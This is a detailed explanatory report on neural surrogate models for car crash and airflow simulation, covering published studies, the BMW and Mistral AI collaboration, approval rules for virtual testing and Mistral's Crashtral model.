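*AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (2025), a technical report from the company, tested the method on public collections of simulated SUVs and aircraft. For the SUVs, the average error in drag was below 1 percent, according to Emmi AI's *AB-UPT Sets New Benchmarks Across Major CFD Datasets* (2025). The company also claimed the best results on all the major public datasets for airflow. *CarBench* (2025), an independent comparison of surrogates for car aerodynamics, checked part of this work by re-running the evaluation of AB-UPT, and confirmed its reported performance. Training took about 5 hours and 40 minutes on a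 single NVIDIA H100 processor.

Emmi AI's product page for *NeuralCFD*, which shares its name with the earlier paper, advertises simulation straight from a computer drawing "without costly re-meshing". But *SMART* (2026), which presents a competing model, points out that AB-UPT takes its anchors from the simulation mesh, so an engineer with a new design would still have to build a mesh, which is part of the work the surrogate is supposed to save. An engineer who wants to skip that step would need the mesh-free variant, so that variant's accuracy is the relevant one.

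Speed is a further complication for Airbus, because airliners cruise close to the speed of sound, where shock waves form on the wings. Mistral AI's *Physics AI research that’s shaping the industry* (2026) lists a December 2025 paper by the Emmi AI team on this kind of flow. Less of the published work helps BMW, because Emmi AI's main results concern steady air moving past a rigid object, where nothing folds, breaks or touches anything else.

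### Adding time

For a car at constant speed, one averaged prediction of the airflow is usually enough. A crash has no steady state, and engineers need to know how the car deforms from one moment to the next.

The network can predict the car's deformed shape at a given time, such as 40 milliseconds, directly from the undamaged car. Alternatively, it can go step by step, predicting the next state from the current one and then using that prediction as the input for the following step.

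Either way, the speed comes from skipping almost all of the solver's tiny steps. Curtosi and colleagues' step-by-step networks advance 5 milliseconds at a time. A solver limited to one-microsecond steps would need 5,000 of them to cover the same interval.

Errors build up when the network predicts step by step. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 mm and also enlarges the existing error by 10 percent, because a node in the wrong place affects the forces around it. After 14 steps the error is about 28 mm, twice the 14 mm that simple addition would give. In a real crash the error can grow suddenly, for example when a small error determines whether two parts touch.

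The training method that needs the least computation makes a step-by-step network's errors accumulate faster. At each step, the training program gives the network the solver's exact state and corrects its prediction of the next one. In use, the network has to work from its own slightly wrong states, which never appeared in training. Rollout training avoids this by running the network through the whole crash, so that the loss includes the accumulated error, but it takes much more memory and computing time.

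Nabian and colleagues tried all three approaches with the same Transolver network. Training on single steps produced noticeably larger errors than rollout training. Direct prediction, a simpler method, was about as accurate as rollout training, and its accuracy varied less between test designs. They still see an advantage in rollout training because each state follows from the one before, as in a real crash. It is reasonable to expect this to help with more complicated crashes, but it did not improve accuracy in their test.

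### Two studies of simulated crashes

In October 2025, Nabian of NVIDIA and Chavare of General Motors published what was, to their knowledge, the first study to use a purely data-driven network to model the crash of an entire vehicle structure rather than a panel or a joint. The structure was a body-in-white, the bare metal body of a car. They simplified it from a public model released by the American road safety agency, leaving about 400,000 nodes, and simulated it hitting a rigid barrier at 56 km/h.

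The dataset contained 150 versions of one design, all with the same shape. The thickness of 33 parts at the front varied by up to 20 percent either way. The solver took about ten minutes per version. Training used 90 percent of the versions, and validation and testing used 5 percent each, so the test set contained only seven or eight designs.

Both kinds of network reproduced the overall crumpling well, and Transolver was more accurate than MeshGraphNet. A prediction took seconds on one graphics processor. For the floor panels under the driver's and front passenger's feet, Transolver's predicted displacement stayed close to the solver's throughout the crash. Its predicted velocities were less accurate, and its accelerations were the least accurate of the three.

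This is a serious weakness for safety work, because the forces on a person's body depend on acceleration. Nabian and colleagues suspect the loss function is responsible, since it measured only errors in position. Another difficulty is that acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, which is itself the rate of change of position, so a fast wobble too small to see in the shape can dominate the acceleration. If a predicted position wobbles by 1 mm fifty times a second, the false acceleration reaches about 100 m/s², or ten times gravity.

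The problem may be solvable. NVIDIA trained a newer network, GeoTransolver, on the same 150 designs and reported "good quantitative agreement" for velocity and acceleration at the same floor panels. The company published graphs but no error figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

The study also did not model metal fracture. Its networks predict where each node moves but not the stress in the material, and they cannot remove connections from the mesh when a part tears.

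Curtosi and colleagues set a harder test in May 2026, using data from the Spanish carmaker SEAT to simulate a car sliding sideways into a pole 254 mm wide at 33 km/h. This is one of the most severe side impacts, because a narrow pole concentrates the force on a small part of the car's body. The researchers varied eight quantities across 200 simulations, including the position of the pole, the thickness of the metal and the shape of the sill below the doors. The networks had to predict the movement of about 280,000 nodes over 70 milliseconds. The researchers used 150 simulations for training, 25 for validation and 25 for testing.

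MeshGeoFLARE was the most accurate of eight networks trained under the same conditions. It is a hybrid that uses graph-network rounds for local detail and a transformer for long distances. The table gives results for five of the eight. "Survival space" is the distance between the pillar behind the front door and the raised tunnel along the middle of the floor, which indicates how much room is left for the person in the seat.

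| Network | Average position error (RMSE) | Mean error in survival space | Spread of that error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshGeoFLARE (hybrid, with contact) | 3.20 mm | −4.2 mm | 10.1 mm |
| MeshTransolver with contact (hybrid) | 4.13 mm | −3.9 mm | 11.7 mm |
| Transolver (transformer) | 4.88 mm | −2.8 mm | 11.5 mm |
| MeshTransolver without contact (hybrid) | 13.60 mm | +46.0 mm | 15.2 mm |
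| MeshGraphNet (graph network) | 16.23 mm | −5.6 mm | 50.5 mm |

Modeling contact between parts made the clearest difference. At each step, the networks "with contact" search their predicted shape for parts that have come close together and include those pairs in the calculation. Adding this to MeshTransolver cut its position error by more than two thirds. Without it, the network predicted on average 46 mm more room for the occupant than the solver did, which makes the design look safer than it is.

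By the end of the crash, MeshGeoFLARE's error had grown to about 6 mm, or 1.4 percent of the average displacement. The percentage makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. The two figures imply that the average node had moved about 43 cm, and much of that was probably the whole car travelling towards the pole, which is easy to predict.

The survival-space figures are more useful to a safety engineer. On average, MeshGeoFLARE errs on the cautious side by underestimating the space, but individual errors vary widely. If they follow a normal distribution, the network would overestimate the space in about a third of designs. It also couldn't reliably rank two designs whose survival space differed by only 5 mm. It could narrow a thousand candidates to the best fifty for the solver to check, but it would be unreliable for choosing the best one.

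A low average error can hide other faults too. Two of the pure transformers in the study scored well, but their predicted metal surfaces had irregular bumps that made the deformation hard to interpret. Curtosi and colleagues published no accuracy figures for acceleration, so their study doesn't settle the question Nabian and colleagues left open. Like the earlier study, theirs didn't model tearing.

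The network made one prediction in 2.6 seconds on a single graphics processor. The solver took about 15 minutes on the study's reduced car model, so the network was roughly 350 times as fast. Curtosi and colleagues also report a speedup of up to 20,000 times, based on the 10 to 15 hours needed to solve a full industrial model. The smaller figure is fairer because the networks learned the reduced model, and a network for the full one would probably be slower.

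### Designs unlike the training data

Both crash studies tested their networks on designs from the same range as the training set. A neural surrogate learns how metal behaves only from its training data and any rules its designers build in. If every rail in that data folds like an accordion, the network will probably predict the same neat fold for a thinner rail that would in fact buckle sideways, and the picture will look as convincing as a correct one.

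Keum and Warey measured this problem most clearly in their work on airflow, which used Emmi AI's AB-UPT. They had 511 simulations of five families of General Motors vehicles, from a small crossover to three large SUVs. The published version of AB-UPT wasn't accurate enough for these production shapes, so they built a larger one with 61 million parameters. They trained it on four families and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each family left out in turn.

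On new designs from familiar families, the error in drag stayed below 8 newtons, or about 2 percent. On a large SUV family that the network had never seen, the average error rose to 75.9 newtons and R² fell to −5.27, even though the training data included two other large SUVs whose size and drag overlapped with its own.

Mistral AI says the point of physics AI is for one model to serve "an entire design family". The General Motors results support this within a family, but they also show that a family can be narrow. Two large SUVs may seem closely related to a carmaker but still be too different for a network to generalize from one to the other.

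Fine-tuning can close much of the gap. Keum and Warey gave each network 20 simulations of the missing family for further training and 10 more for validation, then compared three methods:

- Adjusting all 61 million parameters gave an average R² of 0.40 for pressure drag, the larger part of air resistance. With so few examples, the results were erratic, and for the small crossover they were worse than predicting the average.
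- Adjusting only the last layers gave −3.54. The part of the network that interprets the shape stayed frozen, and it couldn't represent the new vehicles properly.
- Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gave 0.85, with little variation between families. It leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small set of adjustable ones to every layer, so the whole network can adapt, but only within limits.

A manufacturer may not need to start again with each new vehicle, but it does have to recognize when a vehicle is new to the network. The crash networks that Nabian and colleagues built give a single prediction with no estimate of its reliability, which the researchers list among the problems still to solve. One common remedy is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, so engineers would still need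 to run the solver on a sample of designs.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

A surrogate saves nothing until somebody has run the training simulations and trained the network. Let S be the cost of one simulation, N the number of simulations in the dataset, T the cost of training and n the number of designs that engineers want to evaluate. Running the solver on every design costs nS. Using a surrogate costs NS + T, plus a few seconds per prediction, which is small enough to ignore. The surrogate is cheaper when nS > NS + T, or

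n > N + T/S

The number of designs must therefore exceed the number of training simulations plus the cost of training measured in simulations.

In the October 2025 study, each of the 150 simulations took about 10 minutes. Training ran for 8,000 epochs of about 110 seconds each on eight H100 processors. This took just over ten days, about as long as running 1,467 simulations. Including the original 150 simulations, engineers would have to evaluate more than about 1,600 designs before the surrogate saved any time. A version of MeshGraphNet with a tenth as many nodes needed only 16 seconds per epoch and would start saving time after about 360 designs.

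When simulations are slow, the surrogate saves time after far fewer designs. If each simulation took 15 hours and training still took ten days, T/S would fall from 1,467 to about 16, and the surrogate would start saving time overall after roughly 166 designs. Training on a full-vehicle mesh would take longer, so the true figure would be higher, but the surrogate saves the most time where the solver is slowest. The calculation also assumes that the solver runs one simulation at a time. A company with a large computing cluster can run many at once, so it would do better to compare costs in money.

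Engineers will also want to check the most promising designs with the solver, and each check adds one to the break-even number. But they can reduce the compute needed to generate the training data. *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (2026) mixed detailed simulations with quick ones on coarser meshes. For two-dimensional airflow around a wing section, this cut the compute needed for the data by a factor of 2.4 for Transolver and 2.5 for AB-UPT, at the same 2 percent error. The same saving would reduce the compute for 150 crash simulations to that of about 60. The saving may well be smaller in practice, because a coarse mesh can make a rail fold in the wrong place, which would train the network on the wrong behaviour.

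N is also smaller for each later vehicle if fine-tuning works as well for crashes as it did for airflow at General Motors, where 30 simulations were enough. A carmaker that has kept its old simulations has already paid for them. For BMW, the remaining costs are training, preparing old files, and running new simulations for designs its archive doesn't cover.

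## BMW's crash data and the models it wants to train

BMW has far more simulated crashes to learn from than either published crash study used, but it may not be planning to train a neural surrogate, at least at first. It mostly describes its work with Mistral as helping engineers understand simulations that the solver has already finished.

### The agreement and the Large Industry Model

According to Fischer's May announcement, BMW runs thousands of virtual crashes a week and has kept more than one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of results. BMW contributes this data and its engineers' knowledge, and Mistral contributes its ability to train models. The announcement gives no accuracy target, price or duration. *BMW joins forces with Mistral AI on crash simulation* (Jha, 2026) repeated its contents a day later without adding any commercial terms, so it is unclear whether BMW has signed a large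 contract or agreed to a small trial.

BMW wants what it calls a Large Industry Model (LIM), an AI system trained on engineering and simulation data from vehicle development and safety testing. The name refers to the training data rather than a particular design, so a LIM could be a language model fine-tuned on crash reports, a network that takes in the deformed mesh directly, or a combination of the two.

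A general language model has probably learned from textbooks that the rails at the front of a car should fold in a crash to absorb energy. It can't have learned how a particular BMW rail folded in 400 variants if those files never left BMW. The company could let an ordinary model search the archive whenever an engineer asks a question, but Fischer writes that LIMs "embed domain-specific knowledge directly into the AI model", which requires training.

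A model trained on the crash data can pick up patterns spread over thousands of crashes, which no search for a single file would find. But an engineer can't easily trace the model's answers back to the simulations behind them. A search can return the original file, so a useful system would probably include both a trained model and search.

### Analysing finished crashes or predicting new ones

An AI model could help with crash simulation in two quite different ways.

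| | Analysis model | Predictive model (neural surrogate) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Results of a finished simulation | A design that the solver has not run |
| Output | A summary, a comparison or a warning about something odd | The predicted deformation |
| Training data | Simulation results, ideally with engineers' judgements of them | Designs paired with the solver's results |
| Main saving | Engineers' time | Computing and waiting time |
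| Typical mistake | Overlooking a fault that is visible in the results | Predicting a crash that the solver would not produce |

BMW's fullest explanation of the project fits the analysis model, because the tasks it describes all involve examining existing results. BMW Group (2026) wrote in July that the aim was to analyse simulation data faster and find patterns earlier. It said the LIM could identify where a structure absorbs energy, how materials behave under stress and which anomalies engineers should examine more closely.

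In the French technology press, Auffray's *Sur l’IA industrielle, BMW repense l’analyse des crash tests* supports this reading. It describes a foundation model (one trained broadly and then adapted to many tasks) for analysing crash tests, which BMW is developing and building into its own systems with technical help from Mistral. Tarmac Life's *BMW is teaching AI how cars crash* adds that BMW has demonstrated a "Crash Intelligence" assistant. Engineers ask it questions in ordinary language, and it finds the relevant simulations, summarises them and supplies context from earlier tests. Tarmac Life is a small outlet and seems to be the only one to describe the assistant, but its account agrees with BMW's.

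Gosselin (2026) goes further in *Techno décryptée : BMW et l'IA dans les tests d’impact*, saying that the final goal is to predict a crash in seconds instead of 30 hours. Le Monde Informatique's *BMW s'appuie sur Mistral pour simuler ses crash tests* discusses the project alongside a Mistral blog post about physics AI, which is supposed to shorten decisions from days to seconds. Neither article quotes BMW as promising this. The confusion is understandable, because Mistral sells both kinds of model to manufacturers. In December 2026 it launched a true crash predictor, which can calculate a car's deformation in a frontal impact within seconds, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Crash Dynamics (Crashtral)*.

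CoreWeave's *Why Crash Test Is an Ideal Use Case for AI* describes earlier, separate work in which BMW's researchers used old crash data to predict the tibia index, a measure of shin injury that combines bending and compression. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, calls the predictions accurate, though it benefits from promoting this use of AI. The task was also much narrower than Crashtral's, because the tibia index is one number per leg, while describing a deformed car takes millions of positions. BMW could reasonably start with analysis and add prediction later, using much of the same data.

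### One design change, from simulation to road

Suppose an engineer wants to make the front rails of a new BMW 0.2 mm thinner to save weight. She changes the thickness in the digital model and runs a crash simulation. According to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026), a complex simulation takes around 30 hours on roughly 300 processors, and the safety team ran about 90,000 simulations for the latest 7 Series. If every one had been that large, BMW would have needed to run about 77 at a time, day and night, to finish in four years.

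A predictive model would save the most time at this stage. The engineer could try fifty thicknesses in a few minutes and send only the best three to the solver. An analysis model wouldn't help until there were results to analyse.

The next day she opens the results and compares them with those from the previous version. She checks whether the rails folded from the front as intended, whether any welds tore and how far the footwell moved towards the driver. She also has to check other kinds of crash, since a rail that works well against a flat wall may perform poorly when only one corner of the car hits something.

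An analysis model would help, though it wouldn't necessarily get the car finished much sooner. If the solver takes 30 hours and the engineer takes one, even instant analysis shortens the cycle by only about 3 percent. But at 3,000 simulations a week, saving half an hour on each would free 1,500 hours, about what 40 engineers work in a week. That assumes people now study every simulation, which is doubtful. The model may be more useful for examining the results nobody has time to open.

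In this example, the thinner rail buckles sideways. The engineer adds a small crease to make the rail fold in the right place and runs the simulation again. An analysis model might save her several attempts by finding an older car that had the same problem and showing how her colleagues fixed it. A predictive model could quickly compare twenty positions for the crease, but only if its training data included rails that buckle sideways.

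Physical crash tests come late in development. By around 2009, when BMW compared crash solvers, its designers had begun to get their first feedback from real crashes only after the company had made its production tools, according to an account on the engineering site iMechanica. Changing the design at that stage is extremely expensive. Dassault Systèmes (2020), which sells the crash solver Abaqus, says the 6 Series Gran Coupé was the first BMW developed without prototypes. By its account, BMW went straight from the digital design to production tooling, and the first cars off the line crashed much as the simulations had predicted. Dassault has an interest in promoting its solver, but BMW would hardly have taken this risk if it didn't trust the software.

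Because the test comes late, some AI mistakes are much more serious than others. If a surrogate wrongly ranks one rail design above the others, the solver will probably reveal the mistake two days later. If an analysis model misses a torn weld and the engineer relies on it, BMW might not find out until the presses for the body panels are already in place.

### Which crash tests BMW still has to carry out

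Before BMW can sell a new model, it has to prove to an approval authority that the car meets the legal requirements, a process called homologation. In February 2026 BMW announced that it had become the first carmaker in Germany to replace some physical crash tests in this process with simulations. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) accepted the method after the inspection company TÜV SÜD audited it. BMW had been working on it since 2024.

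BMW says it can now replace "a whole series of crash tests" but doesn't say which ones. Gosselin asks whether the more complicated cases, such as side impacts and collisions with poles or pedestrians, still need a physical test.

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which governs the approval of new vehicles, lists the subjects open to virtual testing in an annex. At the end of 2020, the list included door latches, interior fittings and parts that stick out from the body, but not the United Nations regulations on frontal and side impacts (numbers 94, 95 and 137). BMW's approval may not depend on this list, however. Michael Klein, who heads homologation at BMW, said his experts "examined and reinterpreted" the required procedures to find where equivalent methods could apply. Until BMW names the tests, it is safer to assume that the main front and side crash tests still require a real car.

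Under the annex, a manufacturer that uses virtual testing must still run a physical test, show that the simulation gives comparable results and submit a report. It must also tell the authority about any change to the model or software that is likely to invalidate the report.

This last rule would complicate the use of a neural surrogate. The KBA has accepted BMW's conventional simulations but not a network that imitates them, so BMW would need to validate the network separately. Each time BMW trained it on new crashes, its parameters would change and the old report might no longer apply. An analysis model avoids this problem if BMW submits the solver's results and uses the AI only to decide what to look at.

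The United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations is still negotiating broader rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025) records a French proposal from November 2025 for a guideline on virtual testing in approvals. France wants virtual testing to be an optional alternative to physical tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). At a workshop in May 2026, most participants preferred to borrow from the new regulation on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists the questions they had yet to settle, including how to treat uncertainty, how large the safety margins should be and what skills an auditor needs.

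Carmakers also care about Euro NCAP, an independent programme that gives new cars up to five stars for safety. Its ratings have no legal force, but buyers notice them. The BMW iX3 was one of the first two cars rated after a major overhaul of the programme, and it got five stars, according to *Crashtests nach neuen Kriterien* (2026) by the Austrian motoring club ÖAMTC.

Euro NCAP now uses simulations, but only for part of the score. In Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection* (2026), frontal impact is worth 40 points, 30 of them from two crashes of complete cars. The other 10 come from simulations and sled tests, in which a rig jolts the seats, belts and dummies as a crash would, without destroying a car. The ten cases cover speeds from 35 to 56 km/h and dummies ranging from a small woman to a large man. Crashing a car for each case would be very expensive. Klug, Ressi and colleagues, in *Euro NCAP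 Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, present the simulations as a complement to physical crashes that checks whether belts and airbags also work in conditions the standard tests leave out.

Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Crash Protection Virtual Testing* requires manufacturers to submit their simulation results at least two weeks before the physical sled tests of two of the cases, so they can't adjust the simulations to match the official results. BMW could check a predictive model in the same way, by recording its predictions before the solver runs.

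### Why a petabyte of crashes is not yet a training set

BMW's engineers kept these files to develop cars, and twenty years ago they weren't organising them to train neural networks. BMW hasn't explained how it is preparing the files, but the history of its simulations gives an idea of the work involved.

At a petabyte, the archive is probably too small to hold the full results of every crash BMW has simulated. Siemens' *Scalable vehicle crash design* puts today's crash models at 6 to 8 million elements. Suppose a model has 7 million nodes and the solver saves their positions 100 times during a crash. With three coordinates per node and four bytes per coordinate, each crash would take up 8.4 gigabytes before compression. A petabyte would hold about 119,000 such crashes, or 40 weeks of simulations at 3,000 a week. For many crashes, the archive may hold only selected measurements or a video,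 which could be enough to train an analysis model but not a surrogate that has to learn how every node moves.

The files also come from different software. BMW's head of crash simulation praised a solver called PAM-CRASH in an old announcement carried by Just Auto. BMW made Abaqus its only crash solver in 2004, according to Automotive Industries' *Leading German Automaker Selects SIMULIA Solutions for Passive Safety* (2010). Each solver stores its results in its own format, so BMW would have to convert them into a common one. It would also need to match parts across cars, because the left front rail may be part 1204 in one car and part 88317 in another.

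Conversion doesn't remove the differences in physics. In 2004 BMW used simulation mainly to study how the whole vehicle behaved, and it focused on details such as tearing metal and failing spot welds only later. In an early file, an intact weld might mean that the weld was strong enough, or only that the simulation had no way to break it. A network that can't distinguish the two could learn that welds in older cars never fail. BMW could record the solver and its settings for every simulation and include them in the training data. It could also leave out the oldest files or rerun some of those designs, using up to 9,000 processor-hours for each.

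Labels are a problem mainly for the analysis model. A surrogate needs no human labels because the solver's result is the correct answer. But a model that picks out worrying results needs examples of what engineers found worrying, and why. The engineer in the earlier example knows she added the crease because the rail buckled sideways. The archive may contain only two simulations with slightly different rails, with the explanation in a presentation or never written down. BMW could recover some of these explanations by comparing successive versions of a design, since a change often shows what the engineers thought was wrong. It could also ask experienced engineers to label a few thousand crashes, which would be slow but probably worth the money.

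The 90,000 simulations of the 7 Series are also much less varied than simulations of 90,000 different cars would be. Many probably differ only in the thickness of one part or in a single weld. If BMW's researchers chose their test cases at random, almost every test crash would be nearly identical to one in the training data, and a model that had only memorised that data would score very well. A fair test would use a vehicle left out of the training data entirely, as the General Motors airflow study did.

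Engineers would most like help with unusual failures, but the archive probably contains few of them. Rarity also makes false alarms hard to avoid. If 3 of the 3,000 crashes in a week have a serious fault that engineers would otherwise miss, a model that catches all three and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the others would produce 63 warnings, 60 of them false. Engineers might accept this if checking a warning takes five minutes, but after a few months of mostly false alarms they may stop checking carefully. BMW could create more examples by simulating weak welds and badly placed parts, but this would cover only the failures that somebody had thought of.

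### Aerodynamics, robotics and production

BMW is already considering other uses. Auffray mentions aerodynamics, robotics and production processes, consistent with BMW's description of the crash project as a first step. Aerodynamics is the most natural next choice, since Emmi AI designed its methods for airflow. Robotics and production would need different data, such as camera images and factory sensor readings, so the crash archive would help little there.

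By early December 2026, BMW had not published measurements of the crash model's accuracy or the time it saves. Tarmac Life's account of the "Crash Intelligence" assistant describes a demonstration, and BMW has not said how many of its engineers use the assistant.

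## Crashtral, Mistral's crash simulation model

BMW's project is mostly about understanding crashes that the solver has already calculated. Mistral has also built a model, Mistral Crash Dynamics (Crashtral), to predict crashes that nobody has simulated yet. It previewed the model on 3 December 2026, a little over six months after announcing the purchase of Emmi AI, and plans to release the weights openly in January 2027.

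Mistral AI calls Crashtral its first physics foundation model. Mistral trains one network on crashes of several vehicles, and a carmaker then fine-tunes it on a smaller number of simulations of its own vehicle. Crashtral takes a mesh, an impact speed and a moment in the crash, and predicts how far every node has moved. It also predicts the von Mises stress and plastic strain in each piece of deformable sheet metal. Von Mises stress combines the stresses in all directions into one number, which engineers compare with the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently. Plastic strain is the stretch that remains after the crash.

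Crashtral gives engineers more information than the networks that Nabian and colleagues built in 2025, which predicted movement but not stress. A map of plastic strain shows where a rail has nearly reached its limit, even if its final shape looks fine.

### Ten public vehicles

Razzaq (2026) writes in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* that Crashtral's technical report describes 55,049 simulations of complete vehicles. Mistral's researchers ran them with OpenRadioss, an open-source solver, on ten vehicle models that anyone can download. The vehicle models come from the American road safety agency NHTSA and the Center for Collision Safety and Analysis (CCSA) at George Mason University. In every simulation, the full width of the vehicle's front hits a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h (35 mph).

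Pretraining, the broad first stage of training before any fine-tuning, used 39,824 of the simulations and eight of the vehicles, an average of 4,978 crashes per vehicle. The small number of vehicles probably matters more than the large number of variants for learning how a new vehicle will crash.

Generating the data took about 12 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). The average simulation therefore took

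12,000,000 / 55,049 ≈ 218 core-hours

BMW's complex simulations take about forty times as much. The public vehicle models are lighter, with meshes of 0.7 to 2.7 million nodes. CCSA's *2018 Dodge Ram Finite Element Detailed Model* is at the upper end, with 2.69 million nodes in 971 parts. A carmaker's own model can be several times larger.

Dotson (2026), in *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*, wrote that Mistral trained the model on "petabyte-scale simulation data" but didn't name BMW as the source. Coverage like this could lead readers to think that the training data also includes BMW's archive, which holds a petabyte of old crashes. But Mistral could have produced that much data by itself. A petabyte spread over 55,049 simulations is about 18 gigabytes each, which a solver can easily write if it saves velocities and stresses as well as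 positions.

No public report shows that Mistral trained Crashtral on BMW data. In *Mistral Crashtral*, Schock (2026) checked BMW's press release on its work with Mistral and found no connection to the model. Mistral AI also said in May that the BMW collaboration would build "multimodal reasoning models on engineering data", a description that doesn't fit Crashtral. BMW could still fine-tune Crashtral on its archive once the weights are released.

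### How Armadillo turns a mesh into a prediction

Crashtral uses a new kind of transformer that Mistral calls Armadillo. Like Emmi AI's airflow models, it compresses the vehicle data before doing most of its computation, but it follows the way engineers build a crash model, from nodes and elements up to parts and the whole vehicle.

1. The program divides each part into patches of at most 128 neighbouring elements. It measures distance along the metal surface instead of straight through the air, so two opposite walls of a hollow rail don't end up in one patch just because they are 5 cm apart. Each patch becomes a token, a list of numbers that the transformer handles as one unit, much as a language model handles a fragment of a word.
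2. Each part, such as a bumper beam or a door skin, also gets a token. Attention lets every patch use information from every other patch, and every part from every other part.
3. Each spot weld, bolt, joint and adhesive bond gets a connector token, which exchanges information with the patches it holds together.
4. A motion decoder predicts how each part shifts and rotates as if it were rigid. It then corrects the position of each patch within the part and lets the patch curve.
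5. A node decoder adds a small correction for every node, and an element decoder predicts the stress and strain.

A million elements become about 10,000 patches, which cuts the comparisons needed for full attention from a trillion to 100 million.

Crashtral uses the connector tokens because a network given only the positions of the nodes can't distinguish a welded seam from two panels that merely lie side by side. Two sheets of steel in a car may touch along a metre of their length but pass force to each other only through a row of welds.

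The decoders build up a node's movement in layers:

movement of node = movement of its part + correction for its patch + correction for the node

If a node near the front of a rail ends up 503 mm further back, the movement of the whole rail might account for 450 mm, the crumpling of the node's patch for another 50 mm, and the final correction for the last 3 mm. The last decoder has to predict only those 3 mm, so an error there makes the surface slightly rough rather than putting the node in the wrong place altogether.

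None of the tokens that Mistral lists represents contact between surfaces. Curtosi and colleagues found that searching for parts about to touch made the clearest difference to accuracy in their side impacts. Armadillo presumably has to learn from the training crashes which surfaces will meet, using its attention between patches. In a frontal impact with a flat wall, much the same surfaces meet each time, so the network may work well without a search. Side impacts with a pole that can hit anywhere along the car would be a better test.

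Crashtral calculates the state of the crash at any requested moment directly from the undamaged vehicle. *High-Fidelity Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning* (Akhare, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this choice. The paper's step-by-step network was accurate over 14 steps of a car crash but became unstable over 25.

Mistral advertises predictions "in seconds", but for very large meshes this is the time needed to predict a single moment of the crash. Razzaq puts one frame of a 20-million-node mesh at 9 seconds on one NVIDIA H200 processor. A 120-millisecond crash with a frame every 5 milliseconds has 24 frames, and predicting all 24 would take about three and a half minutes. This is still about 400 times faster than a 24-hour simulation, Mistral's upper limit for the most detailed models, and the solver needs hundreds or thousands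 of cores to run that simulation.

### Accuracy on vehicles it knows

Mistral's researchers first tested the architecture on one vehicle, a pickup. They compared Armadillo with seven other designs, including Transolver and CrashSolver, a crash network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Another of the seven was MeshGraphNet-Transformer, which *BAT-NO* (2026) describes as a hybrid of local message passing and attention. The strongest competitor was SMART, which also competes with Emmi AI's AB-UPT in aerodynamics.

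| Size | Armadillo, displacement error | SMART, displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Small (29 million parameters in Armadillo) | 7.80 mm | 9.22 mm |
| Medium (358 million) | 7.33 mm | 8.81 mm |
| Large (1.5 billion) | 7.11 mm | 8.48 mm |

The smallest Armadillo beat the largest SMART, so the architecture clearly helps. Size helped much less, since making Armadillo about 52 times larger cut the error by only 9 percent. An engineer working on one vehicle might reasonably choose the small version to save computing power.

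The difference was larger for bending. Armadillo's error was 0.71 degrees, compared with 0.92 for CrashSolver and 2.83 for SMART. SMART therefore placed the nodes quite well on average but got the folds wrong, which is a serious fault for a crash engineer because the folds absorb the energy. The transformers in the SEAT study had a somewhat similar problem, since they scored well but produced bumpy metal.

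Schock gives further results from 873 pickup crashes, this time for how the vehicle slows down:

| Quantity | Crashtral, average error | SMART, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Change in velocity | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| Occupant load criterion | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Peak deceleration over 5 milliseconds | 5.65% | 7.37% |

The occupant load criterion (OLC) estimates how hard a crash is on the people inside without simulating them. It assumes that a passenger moves forward freely by 65 mm relative to the car before the belt takes hold, and that the belt then slows the passenger at a constant rate over the next 235 mm. The OLC is that constant rate, measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity. If a car slowed from 56.3 km/h at a steady 25 g, its OLC would be about 28 g. The passenger slows more sharply than the car in this example because the free movement leaves less distance for the belt to act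 over.

Peak deceleration has the largest error because it depends on a few milliseconds of the crash, so small fluctuations in predicted position affect it most. The OLC largely smooths out these fluctuations. A designer could use Crashtral to compare how two structures slow the cabin overall, but should be more careful with a claim that one of them lowers the peak by 3 percent.

In another test, on 128 crashes kept out of the training data, the average OLC error was 0.56 g and R² was 0.96. This is a good result, but partly because the crashes varied so much. An R² of 0.96 means that the root-mean-square error is a fifth of the standard deviation of the true values. The root-mean-square error is at least as large as the average error of 0.56 g, so the standard deviation must be at least 2.8 g. Two versions of the same car with slightly different rails may differ by much less, so the 873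 pickup crashes are better evidence on whether Crashtral can tell variants apart.

### One general model against eight specialists

A foundation model makes sense only if learning from several vehicles helps with each of them. To test this, Mistral's researchers compared one model trained on all eight vehicles with eight models, each trained on a single vehicle. *Mistral brings transformer scaling to crash physics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the general model performed better with the same computing budget.

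Steel yields and folds by the same laws in a small car and a heavy pickup, and the general model is trained on eight times as many examples of this as a specialist. The specialist could still easily have done better, because it can devote all its parameters to one arrangement of rails and crossmembers. Razzaq notes that the result depends on scale. Mistral also says accuracy improves with more data and larger models, and that the 1.5-billion-parameter version is the most accurate. A company that trained a small general model on a few hundred crashes might not get the same benefit.

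O'Shei describes this as scaling laws applying to structural deformation. In language models, scaling laws are regular curves that let developers predict how much a larger model or more text will reduce the error. Such a curve would help a carmaker decide whether to pay for another ten thousand simulations. But variants of familiar vehicles are much cheaper to add than new vehicles, and a curve for variants doesn't necessarily apply to new vehicles.

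It is encouraging that Crashtral outperformed the specialist models, but few carmakers would have to choose between the two, because nobody developing one new car would run 5,000 simulations just to train a specialist. They would rather know how few simulations Crashtral needs for a car outside its training data.

### The unfamiliar pickup

Crashtral does badly on vehicles that weren't in its training data. Its displacement error on one such vehicle, a pickup, was 106.2 mm. After fine-tuning on 100 simulations of that pickup, the error fell to 16.9 mm.

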